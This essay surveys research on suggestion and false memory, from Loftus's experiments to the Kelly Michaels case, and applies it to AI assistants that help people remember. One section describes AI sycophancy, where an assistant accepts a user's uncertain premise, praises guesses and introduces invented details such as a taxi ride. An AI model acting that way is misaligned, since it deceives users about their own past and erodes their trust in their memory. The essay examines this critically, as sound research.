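# What forensic interviewing research implies for AI assistants that help people remember

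## Memory, interview questions and the assistant's role

Forensic interviewing means questioning witnesses, victims and suspects to get an account of a past event that an investigator or a court can rely on. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, largely because the way an interviewer asks questions can change what a witness reports. People now ask AI assistants, the chatbots and voice systems that run on large language models, to help them remember where they lost a ring, who said what in an argument, or what happened in part of their childhood. An assistant that replies with questions is doing some of an interviewer's work, even if its developers didn't intend it to.

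In an invented example, a woman tells an assistant that she has lost a grey scarf and last remembers having it at a friend's dinner on Saturday. The assistant asks what she remembers of the evening. She writes that they ate, they talked in the kitchen for a while, and she went home at about eleven. The assistant then asks, "When you were in the taxi home, was the scarf on the seat beside you?" She never mentioned a taxi, so it is an introduced detail, meaning a fact about the past event that the assistant states, offers or presupposes before the user has mentioned it. If she clearly remembers walking home, she will probably say so, and the question will do little harm. If her memory of the journey is hazy, the question may lead her to remember a taxi ride that never took place.

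### Memory as reconstruction

Plato compared memory to a block of wax that takes the impression of a seal ring. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* traces this idea through Augustine's storehouse of images to Hume, and calls it the "xerox model", on which remembering produces a copy of the original. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett attacked this picture in his book *Remembering* (1932). In his most famous experiment, as Cambridge University Press describes it, people read a Native American story about ghosts and retold it later, changing the details that made no sense to them. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction". A person starts from a few details that stand out and builds the rest with the help of a schema, his word for the organised past experience that a person brings to a new case. The woman with the scarf remembers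 the kitchen and the hour, but much of the rest of her Saturday may come from what such evenings are usually like.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments could not show that memory is always unreliable, though textbooks often say they did. He chose exotic stories because he expected them to change in the retelling, his participants wrote their versions out alone, and he thought that experimental conditions favoured abbreviation. He also recorded impressive recall, including a woman who could still produce two proper names from the ghost story some ten years later. On his theory, material that fits a person's schemas should survive more or less intact, and distortion occurs where the fit is poor. Wagoner adds in *The Constructive Mind* that "reconstructive" has increasingly come to mean "distorted", whereas Bartlett meant that people form and use the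 past to meet present needs. The moderate reading, that memory is sometimes but not always unreliable, seems better supported. On that reading, an assistant has good reason to draw out the user's own account and should not replace it with a more plausible one.

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (taking the experience in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back). *State-Dependent Memory* describes how people leave things out, elaborate and add inferences while encoding an event, and how they fill out the stored fragments with general knowledge when retrieving it. Many of these changes are useful. *Defending the narrative self* reports the psychologist Daniel Schacter's view that they help people draw what they need from past experience.

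An assistant is involved only at retrieval, so if the woman never noticed where she put the scarf down, no question will help her remember, and pressing her encourages her to guess. She also encodes whatever she reads and pictures while trying to remember as a new experience, and she may draw on it the next time she thinks about Saturday.

She then has to tell the two experiences apart. Psychologists call this source monitoring, which means judging whether a remembered detail came from the event, a later conversation, a photograph or imagination. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. According to the framework in *Monitoring what is real*, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from features such as colours and sounds, place and time, emotional tone, and any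 trace of the effort of thinking the memory up. Someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures will tend to conclude that it came from the radio. Memories of perceived events usually have more sensory and contextual detail, and memories of imagined events usually have more traces of mental effort, but these are average differences and the two kinds overlap.

The taxi can pass this check. To answer the question, the woman pictures a back seat with a grey scarf on it. The picture has colour and a location, fits what she knows about going home late, and took almost no effort to form. A few days later she may recall the picture but forget the question that prompted it, and the picture's features then suggest that it came from Saturday night. She would then have a false memory, meaning that she remembers something that did not happen and does not just believe that it happened. This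 is one way the misinformation effect can arise, which is the change in what people report about an event after they encounter wrong information about it.

### The ladder of question types

Interview researchers sort questions by how much each one supplies to the person answering. The table applies their five categories to the Saturday dinner.

| Type | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything you remember about Saturday evening." | A topic |
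| Cued invitation | "You mentioned talking in the kitchen. Tell me more about that." | A detail of her own, as a starting point |
| Directive question | "Who was in the kitchen?" | The kind of answer wanted, about something she raised |
| Option-posing question | "Did you have the scarf on when you left?" | The possible answers, either of which she can pick without remembering |
| Suggestive question | "When you were in the taxi home, was the scarf on the seat beside you?" | A taxi, a seat and a place for the scarf |

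Invitations and cued invitations both call for free recall, in which people tell what they remember in their own words and order, without specific questions. *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* codes an invitation as cued when it uses something the person has already mentioned to prompt further recall.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, summarise what each question type tends to produce in interviews with children. Invitations bring the longest and most accurate answers. Directive questions bring narrower answers that are generally accurate. Option-posing questions get very brief replies, and children may guess or go along with the interviewer. Suggestive questions carry the highest risk of false information. Because this ranking comes from interviews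 with children, it does not show how steeply accuracy falls for an adult typing to an assistant.

The lower types of question are sometimes useful. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, interviewers asked children about a staged event in which each child had chosen a plaster. The interviewers could ask "which plaster did you choose?", or use an either/or question to clear up a contradiction, but they were trained to follow the answer with an open prompt such as "tell me more about that". The researchers counted suggestive prompts as interviewer errors.

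Grammar is a poor guide to these categories. The option-posing and suggestive questions in the table can both be answered yes or no, but only the suggestive one introduces a taxi. "Where did you put the scarf when you got home?" has the form of a directive question but assumes that the scarf got home. "Who was in the kitchen?" is harmless only because she brought up the kitchen herself. Anyone classifying an assistant's question therefore needs the whole conversation before it.

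### Four meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers often call it confabulation when people answer without a memory to draw on. In its broadest sense, the word means producing details that were not part of the event, without intending to deceive. Four research traditions understand it differently, and findings from one do not automatically apply to another.

The oldest use of "confabulation" is clinical. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man whose memory disorder resulted from a lack of thiamine after heavy drinking. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there two days. He also said that his brother, who visited every week, had emigrated, and that he himself had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true thirty years earlier. Clinicians distinguish spontaneous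 confabulation from provoked confabulation, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines as occurring in response to direct questions. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that healthy people also sometimes fill gaps in memory this way.

Such answers are sincere. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. Asked how he could then have four children, he defended his claim by saying that they were adopted, which was also false. An assistant that points out a contradiction to a user with a damaged memory could likewise prompt a second false claim.

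Experimenters deliberately induce confabulation in the laboratory. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes the original procedure, in which children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions, some about things that weren't in it, such as what was stolen when nothing was. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when sure. A week later, the experimenters asked both groups what they had talked about and what they had actually seen. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (2023), a meta-analysis of such experiments, supports the claim that people can later report their forced inventions as true. It also cautions that the question may do as much damage as the guess, since asking what was stolen tells the person that there was a theft.

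*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" only for a language model's wrong answers that persist whatever one changes when running the model, and gives information missing from the training data as one cause. The paper explicitly borrows from the human case, where confabulation goes with absent memories. The comparison is loose, since a patient like Henry once had the memories and a chatbot was never at the dinner, but both produce plausible falsehoods. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), researchers collected realistic false text by having people answer questions they did not know the answers to. One answer about American retirement accounts invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax but used correct financial vocabulary throughout, which made it plausible in the same way as a taxi at eleven at night.

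The last use of "confabulation" is as a scoring category in interview studies. In *Rapport building and witness memory*, calling a brown bag black counts as an error, while reporting something that was not there counts as confabulation. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* gives the example of a witness reporting a hat on someone who wore no headgear. This score marks a mismatch with the film, whatever the cause. The witness may have guessed, inferred the hat, or picked it up from a question.

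### Two ways for a method to fail

In this scoring, errors and confabulations are both commission errors, which are false details added to an account. Omission errors are true details that the person does not recall. An account can have more of one kind without having more of the other. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* compared eyewitnesses who have little or no mental imagery with typical witnesses, scoring their accounts against a list of 71 correct details. The witnesses with little or no imagery gave less complete but no less accurate accounts.

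A single figure can hide this. *Rapport building and witness memory* computes percentage accuracy, as is common, by dividing the correct details by all the details reported. Suppose there were forty details of the Saturday evening worth recalling. With one method the woman recalls ten, all correct, and scores 100%. With another she recalls eighteen correctly and two wrongly, and scores 90%. The second method recovers eight more true details but adds two false ones. Whether that is better depends on what she wants the memory for. A false lead about a scarf means a wasted call to a taxi firm, but a false detail in an accusation may lead to someone losing their job. An assistant that declined to help would add no false details but would be useless, so any method for helping people remember should be judged by both the true details it misses and the false ones it adds.

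Both counts also require a record of what happened. Experimenters have the film, but an assistant in ordinary use almost never has an equivalent, so the conversation alone doesn't show which details are missing or which were added.

### The assistant as interviewer

Like a forensic interviewer, an assistant that helps people remember chooses which questions to ask. *MemoCue* (2025) presents an assistant that matches a user's query to a recall strategy, such as rebuilding the scene from its surroundings and emotions, using sights and smells, or going back along the timeline. With any of these strategies, the wording of a question determines how much information it supplies. For example, asking about the smell of garlic suggests a detail to the user, whereas asking what the kitchen smelled of introduces only the topic.

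Like the interviewer, the assistant was not there. It usually has only the user's words and a general sense of how such evenings go, and its question about the taxi came from that general sense. Its questions still carry some authority, because a user who has had good answers from it on tax and cooking may reasonably suppose that it has some basis for asking about a taxi.

Sun and colleagues warn interviewers against trying to confirm their own assumptions about what happened. An assistant's typical bias may instead be to confirm the user's assumptions. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or elaborate on what a user says whether or not it is true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes cases where a model merely proceeds as if a premise were true, if this weakens its independent judgement or keeps it from making a needed correction. *OP-Bench*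 (2026), a set of tests for assistants with long-term memory, includes questions that open with phrases like "Do you remember" and refer to made-up memories, to test whether the assistant accepts them. If the woman says she thinks there might have been a taxi, a sycophantic reply would assume she took one and ask about the driver.

A forensic interviewer works for an investigation, and the methods with the most research behind them, the cognitive interview and the NICHD protocol, serve that purpose. But a person using an AI assistant chooses her own purpose. She may want a list of likely places to search, and then guesses are welcome as long as she knows they are guesses. Often nothing legal is at stake, although that can change later, for example if she discusses a row at work with the assistant and a formal complaint follows.

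Perhaps the largest difference is that an assistant may hold records. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant for personal recall that is instructed to answer only from the user's stored memories, to say when a memory is not available, and to invent no personal details. If the woman's stored notes include a taxi receipt from Saturday night, an assistant that mentions the taxi is still introducing a detail, but she can check the source, provided the assistant tells her about the receipt. Another of *REMORA*'s prompts removes from the answer any context and explanation the user didn't ask for, which could easily include the source of a detail.

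## Laboratory experiments on suggestion

Nobody filmed the woman's Saturday evening, so there is no way to check whether a question about a taxi changed her memory of it. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing people a film or a set of slides, giving some of them wrong information about it afterwards, and comparing what the groups report. When people are assigned to the groups at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the wrong information. Psychologists have studied the misinformation effect this way since the mid-1970s, and in the 1990s they began to test whether people can also come to remember whole events that never happened.

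### Changing a detail

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) tested how the verb in a question affects estimates of speed. Forty-five students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film they wrote an account in their own words and then answered specific questions, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine read the same question with "smashed into", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" in place of "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed into", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The cars' actual speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash and 36.1 mph for one of the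 40 mph crashes.

Loftus and Palmer pointed out that the verb in a question could change a student's speed estimate without changing the memory. A student wavering between 30 and 40 mph might choose 40 because the question said "smashed". Their second experiment therefore tested whether the verb also affected answers about something the speed question hadn't mentioned. They showed 150 students a film with a four-second crash, then asked 50 of them about the speed with "smashed", 50 with "hit", and 50 not at all. A week later, all the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

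The higher speed estimates explain only part of this. Among students who had given similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average. But two thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass. Six people reported glass although no one had suggested a violent crash to them, so an option-posing question such as "Did you see any broken glass?" evidently draws some false answers by itself.

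In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns tested the effect of a wrong detail in a question, rather than a loaded verb. They showed students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drove up to a junction, turned and knocked down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The researchers later asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign, and named the wrong sign to half the students. After twenty minutes on another task, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one from each pair that they had seen before. The right slide was picked by 75% of students whose question had named the right sign but only 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

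The wrong sign appeared in a question about something else. A student trying to remember a passing car had no particular reason to check whether the sign was right, just as a woman trying to remember her scarf has no particular reason to check the detail about the taxi. In experiments of this type, around 30% of participants report the misinformation on a later memory test, according to *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025).

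### Whether the original memory survives

Loftus took such results to mean that the new information had merged with the old or replaced it. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the test could not show this. Suppose 100 people see a hammer in some slides, and by the time of the test only 40 remember it. If nobody has misled them, the other 60 guess between a hammer and a screwdriver, 30 guess right, and the group scores 70%. Now suppose all 100 have read a text that mentions a screwdriver. If half of the 60 remember the text and choose the screwdriver, and the rest guess, the group scores 55%, even though the text didn't erase anyone's memory of the hammer. The score falls further if some of the 40 remember both tools but assume that the experimenter's text must be right.

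McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the test so that people chose between the hammer and a new item, a wrench. Anyone who had forgotten the hammer now had to guess, whether or not they had read the misleading text, so the two groups should differ only if the text had damaged memories of the hammer. Across six experiments, misled people scored 37% on the old test, while the others scored 72%. On the new test, misled people scored 72% and the others 75%.

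Later work gave some support to both views. David Payne and colleagues (1994) pooled several dozen experiments that used the new test and found that misled people scored a few points lower, which suggests a small real loss of memory. Stephen Lindsay (1990) removed the motive to trust the text by telling people that it contained no right answers to the test questions. Some still reported its details as things they had seen, mostly when the text and the slides had been hard to tell apart, so they were making a source-monitoring error rather than deferring to the text. In contrast, Wells, Olson and Charman, in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003), cite an experiment with faces in which a misleading label caused errors on an immediate test but not 48 hours later, as though the original memory had come back. *Inducing resistance to the misinformation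 effect by means of reinforced self-affirmation* assumes that many misled people still remember both versions, and uses positive feedback to make them less inclined to give the wrong one.

The woman will tell her friends that she took a taxi whether she has only deferred to the assistant or its suggestion has merged with her memory of walking home. If she has only deferred, she still has the original memory and can recover it once she has a reason to doubt the taxi. If the two have merged, a correction may come too late.

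### Forced guesses and confirming feedback

Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, had witnesses make up the false detail themselves, whereas the experimenter supplied it in the experiments described so far. Participants watched a film clip set at a summer camp, in which a man falls off a chair and is not visibly hurt. An interviewer then asked each participant where the man was bleeding. Many protested that they had seen no blood, but the interviewer insisted on an answer, so they made one up, for example that he had cut his knee. The interviewer responded to some of these inventions neutrally, by repeating the word "knee" and moving on, and to others by saying that "knee" was the correct answer.

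A week later, a different interviewer warned the participants that some of the earlier questions had been about things that never happened, and asked what they had really seen. They more often claimed to have seen their own inventions, and were more confident about them, when the first interviewer had confirmed them. When they described the film freely one to two months after that, they were also more likely to mention inventions that had been confirmed. These effects also appeared in people who had openly resisted making up an answer.

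Rich et al. have since tested larger inventions. They forced participants to make up events to explain part of what they had seen, and a week later asked for a free account. Participants included more of the invented events if the interviewer had said something like "that's right!" than if the interviewer had reacted neutrally. In a second experiment, confirming feedback still had this effect even though the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before they gave their accounts. Free recall usually produces the most accurate reports, but here it included the false material.

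An assistant can easily follow the same sequence. It asks the woman for her best guess about where the scarf is, she types "maybe the back seat of the taxi?", and it replies that this is a really useful detail. That reply is confirming feedback, which tells a person that an answer was right or valuable when the speaker has no independent knowledge of the event. Unlike the participants in the experiments, the woman can decline to guess. The assistant also plainly wasn't at the dinner, whereas the laboratory interviewer could plausibly have seen the film. Both differences should weaken the effect, but these experiments can't show by how much.

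Confirming feedback can also change how sure a person is without changing what they report, as Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998). Participants watched a video of a culprit and then tried to pick him out of a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked someone was wrong. After they chose, the experimenters told some of them, at random, "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person, and told the rest nothing. Compared with the people told nothing, the first group later remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view, paying more attention, making out more of the face and deciding faster.

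By 2003, according to Wells and colleagues, researchers had tested more than 1,150 participants in such experiments, and the effect exceeded one standard deviation in some conditions. Feedback also inflates the certainty of witnesses who chose correctly, but by less. In their own experiment, 253 students watched a man drop a bomb down an air shaft and then picked the wrong person from six photographs. The researchers gave the feedback either immediately or two days later, and sometimes waited two days before asking about certainty. Confirming feedback distorted the answers just as much in every arrangement, although the researchers had expected the delays to matter.

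Their explanation is that people form hardly any memory of how sure they were or how well they could see. When asked, they infer the answer from what they now know, reasoning that if their choice was right, their view must have been good. In an earlier experiment that supports this, feedback had almost no effect on witnesses who had first spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention. Feedback also affects witnesses outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* covers 134 witnesses to real crimes who attended line-ups in the United Kingdom. Before they learned whether they had picked the suspect, their answers to several questions about their memory helped to distinguish those who had from those who had picked someone else.

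Inflated certainty does little harm to the woman with the scarf, but it does more when a user is deciding whether to confront her brother over something he said ten years ago, and an assistant has called each recovered detail a breakthrough. She may go into that conversation sure of things she first typed with a question mark, and her certainty will persuade others, because people judge an eyewitness mainly by how confident she seems.

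### When recalling first makes things worse

Asking people to recall an event first doesn't completely protect them from later suggestions. The students in Loftus and Palmer's experiment wrote their own accounts before they read the question with the verb in it, and the verb still affected their answers.

*Retrieval practice enhances new learning* describes a 2009 experiment by Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich in which participants watched a video of a terrorist attack. Some then took a test on specific details while the others did something unrelated. Everyone was then given an account of the video that contained misinformation, followed by a final test. Surprisingly, the people who had taken the early test reported more of the misinformation. The researchers called this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, which *Telling a good story* defines as recalling an event making a witness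 more open to later misinformation. One explanation is that trying to retrieve something prepares people to learn whatever comes next on the same subject, which in this experiment included misinformation.

*The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports that an early test can also make people less suggestible, depending on how much time passes between the stages. The early tests in this research have typically used cued recall or recognition, so they are closer to directive and option-posing questions than to an invitation to tell the whole story.

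Chat assistants often work in this order. They ask a few specific questions, the user searches her memory, and within seconds they send back a summary. If she said only that she left at eleven and the summary adds that she took a taxi, she reads the error when these experiments found people most susceptible to misinformation. Asking the user to recall is still worthwhile, because without it there would be nothing to summarise, but the assistant should take particular care over what it writes immediately afterwards.

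### Whole events

*False memories in forensic psychology* stresses that making people believe they saw a false detail is very different from making them believe they lived through an entire false episode. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to create false memories of a whole episode. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes how they recruited 24 people and asked a parent or older sibling of each for true stories from when the participant was between four and six. Each participant then received a booklet with three of these stories and one the researchers had made up, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall or department store at about the age of five, cried, got help from an elderly woman, and was reunited with the family. The relative had provided names and places for the false story and confirmed that nothing like it had happened. Participants wrote down what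 they remembered of each story and then discussed all four in two interviews over the next few weeks. Six of the 24 (25%) came to report some memory of being lost.

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 participants, after excluding 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. The researchers published their plans and coding rules in advance. They coded a memory as "full" if the person substantially remembered the event, and as "partial" if the person remembered any element of it, however small. Speculation alone did not count. The share of participants who reported a false memory was 15% in the booklets, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second (8% full and 27% partial).

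The interviewers used prompts that an AI assistant might also use. They asked mostly open questions, encouraged people to imagine and speculate, and said things like "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you." Sometimes they added a piece of the story, for example by asking whether a sister had been there too. In the second interview, one participant said that she had remembered none of it a week before, but now had "snapshots" of running down some stairs into a shop and of an old woman in a navy skirt. The booklet had mentioned an elderly woman, but the participant apparently added the skirt herself.

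The same encouragement also brought out more true memories. Participants reported remembering 75% of the real events in the booklet, 82% in the first interview and 87% in the second. Judged by this figure alone, the interviews would look successful. Even this gain is a little uncertain, because the booklets also described the true events, and some of the later "memories" of them may have come from the text.

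Murphy and colleagues suggest that imagining may account for part of the rise. When people imagine having done something as a child, such as breaking a window, they often become more confident that they did it. Psychologists call this imagination inflation. In the usual experiment, people rate how likely it is that various things happened to them, imagine some of them in detail, and later rate them all again. These experiments normally measure belief, so the effect doesn't by itself show that anyone has acquired a memory. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, who cover these experiments in their review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016), find that imagining raises belief only slightly. Imagining seems to matter more when combined with an outside claim that the event took place.

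Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) re-coded 423 participants' reports from eight published memory implantation studies with a single scheme so that the results could be compared. They classed 30.4% of the reports as false memories, and a further 23% of participants had accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details from the participant's own life and an imagination exercise, but no photograph of the supposed event. An assistant that has read a user's diary or earlier chats could include such personal details without intending to persuade, and a prompt such as "try to picture the room" is an imagination exercise.

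### The dispute over rates

Brewin and Andrews argue that false childhood memories are not easy to create. They conclude from their review that about 47% of participants in implantation studies had some experience of remembering the false event, but that only 15% had what would count as a full memory. Many of the rest, they argue, had come to believe a story from a trusted source, or were speculating about it because an interviewer kept asking.

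Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. They also objected to treating any laboratory figure as an upper limit, because false memories become richer and more common with each additional interview. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews cited the re-coding by Scoboria's group, then unpublished, as support for their view. In the published version, 11% of participants were in the strictest category, another 11% in the next and 9% in a "partial" one. The same transcripts can therefore give a rate of about 11, 22 or 30%, depending on which categories are counted as false memories.

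The argument started again when Murphy and colleagues made their interviews public and Andrews and Brewin (2024) re-coded them. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) summarises the result. The false story had six core details, and participants whom Murphy's team had judged to have a false memory explicitly recalled an average of 1.47. A fifth of those with "full" memories didn't explicitly recall being lost. About half of the accounts that Murphy's team had classed as memories also included an experience that may have been real, such as getting lost in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin excluded these cases and required both a minimum number of core details and the participant's own agreement that it was a memory, which left 4%.

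In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Kimberley Wade and colleagues answer that this removes genuine false memories along with the doubtful ones. If people build memories out of whatever material they have, a false memory of being lost should contain details from other shops and other frightening experiences. This reply seems right and fits Bartlett's account of remembering. Andrews and Brewin make a stronger point when they say that many of the 35% remembered very little. Murphy and colleagues' own measures support this. Participants rated the clarity of the false event at 3.2 out of 10 and the true events at 6.1, and 85% picked out the false story once they learned that one of the four was invented.

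The table shows how much the answer depends on the criterion. All the rows come from the same study, but the jurors saw only 111 of the 123 accounts.

| What counts as a false memory of being lost | Share |
|---|---|
| The researchers find a full or partial memory | 35% |
| The researchers find a full memory | 8% |
| The participant says they remember it | 14% |
| The participant says they remember it or believe it happened | 66% |
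| Members of the public, acting as jurors, judge that the person is remembering | 39% |
| The account passes Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | 4% |

None of these figures is very exact. Szojka and colleagues point out that independent coders in both teams agreed only moderately. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.60 in Murphy's study and as low as 0.49 in the re-coding. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8.

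Both camps accept that belief and memory differ. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) criticised a study by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015), which had reported false memories of committing a crime in 70% of participants, and argued that researchers should report false beliefs and false memories separately. For someone using an assistant, a false belief alone can do harm. Murphy and colleagues cite experiments in which people who came to believe they had had a childhood experience with a certain food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered the experience. The 66% in the table doesn't measure gullibility, because participants thought the story came from their mothers, and it is reasonable to believe your mother about your own childhood. A user doesn't have that reason to believe an assistant's guess about her childhood.

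### Undoing a suggestion

Warning people afterwards that they received false information cuts their false reports by around half, according to research that Bücken and colleagues review. Debriefing can also lead people to give up a richer false memory. *Unringing the bell* reports that it worked in Murphy's study, where participants learned that the researchers had invented the story about them getting lost. Only three of the 123 participants had reported the memory from the booklet onwards and still claimed it after the debriefing, and those three may really have been lost.

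An interviewer can seldom give such a warning, because nobody knows which parts of a witness's account are false. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2021) therefore tried a warning that doesn't require this knowledge. Over three interviews, they suggested to people plausible childhood events that had not happened, such as running away or being in a car accident. With mild suggestion 27% formed a false memory or belief, and with strong suggestion 56% did. In a fourth session the interviewer explained that what feels like a memory can come from family stories or photographs, and in a fifth that repeated questioning can produce false memories. After each explanation, the interviewer asked about the events again. False reports fell to between 15 and 25%, about the same as after the first interview, with no loss of true memories.

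The benefit is smaller when the false material is a detail. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments in which an educational video about memory errors, shown after the misinformation, raised the share of correct answers on questions about the misleading details from 59% to 64% and from 56% to 62%. Warnings can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, people who had not been misled answered fewer questions correctly after a warning because they had begun to distrust accurate memories.

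Bücken and colleagues' own attempt to reduce false memories failed. Their method did not rely on relatives. The 294 participants marked which childhood events on a list had happened to them. In the next session, the researchers showed each participant five events they had supposedly confirmed, one of which the participant had actually denied. At that point, 15% believed that the denied event had happened and another 3.4% reported remembering it. Before a third session, half of the participants practised telling the sources of memories apart. In that session, 20.4% of the trained group held a false belief and 5.1% a false memory, compared with 22.3% and 2.9% of the untrained group.

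One likely reason is that these participants thought they were the source. Someone who asks themselves "did another person tell me this?" will not identify anyone else as the source. An assistant with a long-term memory can cause the same problem if it misreads an old conversation and tells the woman, "You mentioned last month that you always take a taxi home." She has little reason to doubt her own word. Unlike the police interviewer, though, the assistant has a complete transcript. It can't know how she got home, but it can check whether she or the assistant mentioned the taxi first, and a warning about that one detail would not affect her other memories.

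### From the laboratory to ordinary conversation

The film experiments are good evidence that the wording of a question affects what people report. Students who saw the same crash and were asked questions differing in only one verb differed in how often they reported broken glass, and it is hard to see what else could have caused this. Implantation studies are weaker evidence of cause because they usually have no comparison group that hears no suggestion. They rely instead on a relative's word that the event never happened or, in Bücken's method, on the participant's own earlier denial. The difference between mild and strong suggestion in the study by Oeberst's team helps make up for the missing comparison group.

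Researchers disagree about whether laboratory experiments understate or overstate how often suggestion misleads people elsewhere. In their reply to Andrews and Brewin, Wade and colleagues suggested that laboratory rates might be too low, because real cases can involve influences that make false memories more likely. Szojka and colleagues accept that such influences exist but argue that, for allegations of child sexual abuse, laboratory rates are too high. They list what it takes to implant a memory in the laboratory: a ready-made story with a beginning and an end, a trusted relative who vouches for it, true stories placed around it to make it credible, nothing at stake, and repeated sessions. An assistant matches neither account well. It has no relative to vouch for it, but it can be available every night for a year, and most of what it suggests will be ordinary. This ordinariness matters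 because Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* that highly plausible events produce more false beliefs, provided that people think the event happened only once, as they might with a single taxi ride.

The laboratory rate also can't serve as a rate for conversations, because it measures only one of the three probabilities involved. The chance that a conversation leaves someone with a false detail is roughly the chance that the assistant introduces a detail, times the chance that the detail is wrong, times the chance that the person adopts it. Experimenters set the first two to 100% and measure the third. Suppose the third is 30%, as in the typical misinformation experiment, and half of the details an assistant introduces are wrong. If the assistant introduces a detail in one conversation out of five, about three conversations in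 a hundred will leave someone with a false detail. If it does so in one out of fifty, about three in a thousand will. Estimating the rate for a given product therefore requires counting the details it introduces in real conversations.

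## Court cases and recovered-memory therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some investigators threatened children, and some therapists spent years persuading women that they had grown up in satanic cults. Most believed they were helping. Court files preserve part of what they said and show how suggestion works over months on people who have a great deal at stake. Laboratory experiments cannot show this, because no ethics committee would let an experimenter treat people this way.

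### The Kelly Michaels case

Margaret Kelly Michaels, a college student with no teaching experience, joined the Wee Care Day Nursery in Maplewood, New Jersey, in September 1984. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), nobody complained about her in the seven months she worked there. On the day she resigned, a nurse was taking a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally when he remarked, unprompted, that his teacher did this to him at nap time. His mother reported the remark to the authorities soon afterwards, but she hadn't mentioned it to the doctor, who therefore did not look for signs of abuse.

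About two weeks later, a consultant told parents at a meeting that there were three victims and urged them to find out whether their own children were victims too. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists' *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), which researchers wrote to criticise the interviews, describes this meeting. A state investigator then held 82 interviews with the children in under seven weeks. He testified that he saw the interview as "the beginning of the healing process", so he had assumed from the start that the children had been harmed.

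Transcripts of 39 interviews with 34 children survive. Investigators told 15 of the children that Kelly was in jail because she had done bad things, and told 17 that other children had already reported her. They asked 29 of the children questions that indicated or strongly suggested that sexual acts had taken place. Children who cooperated received mock police badges.

The court's appendix covers two interviews with a three-year-old, R.F. In the first, she said that Kelly was in jail for doing bad things, but only to one other child, and she insisted that nobody had hurt her. Twelve days later she told a detective that Kelly "did a lot of bad things to me", although she didn't know what they were. The detective asked whether Kelly had ever said she could turn into a monster. R.F. said yes, and when he asked what Kelly had told her, she repeated his suggestion about the monster. When asked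 what made Kelly a bad girl, she answered, "She readed." R.F. had adopted the accusation before she had any details to give, and she still denied that Kelly had hurt her.

Another investigator asked a four-year-old whether Kelly had hurt him with a fork, and the boy said he had forgotten. The investigator and a colleague kept asking what she had done and promised that he could go once he told them. About a dozen prompts later, he said it was the fork. Anyone who heard only that answer would have thought the boy had brought up the fork himself. A six-year-old kept saying until the end that he never saw anybody get hurt, even though an investigator offered him a tour of the jail and said he would have to tell the boy's friends that the boy didn't want to help them.

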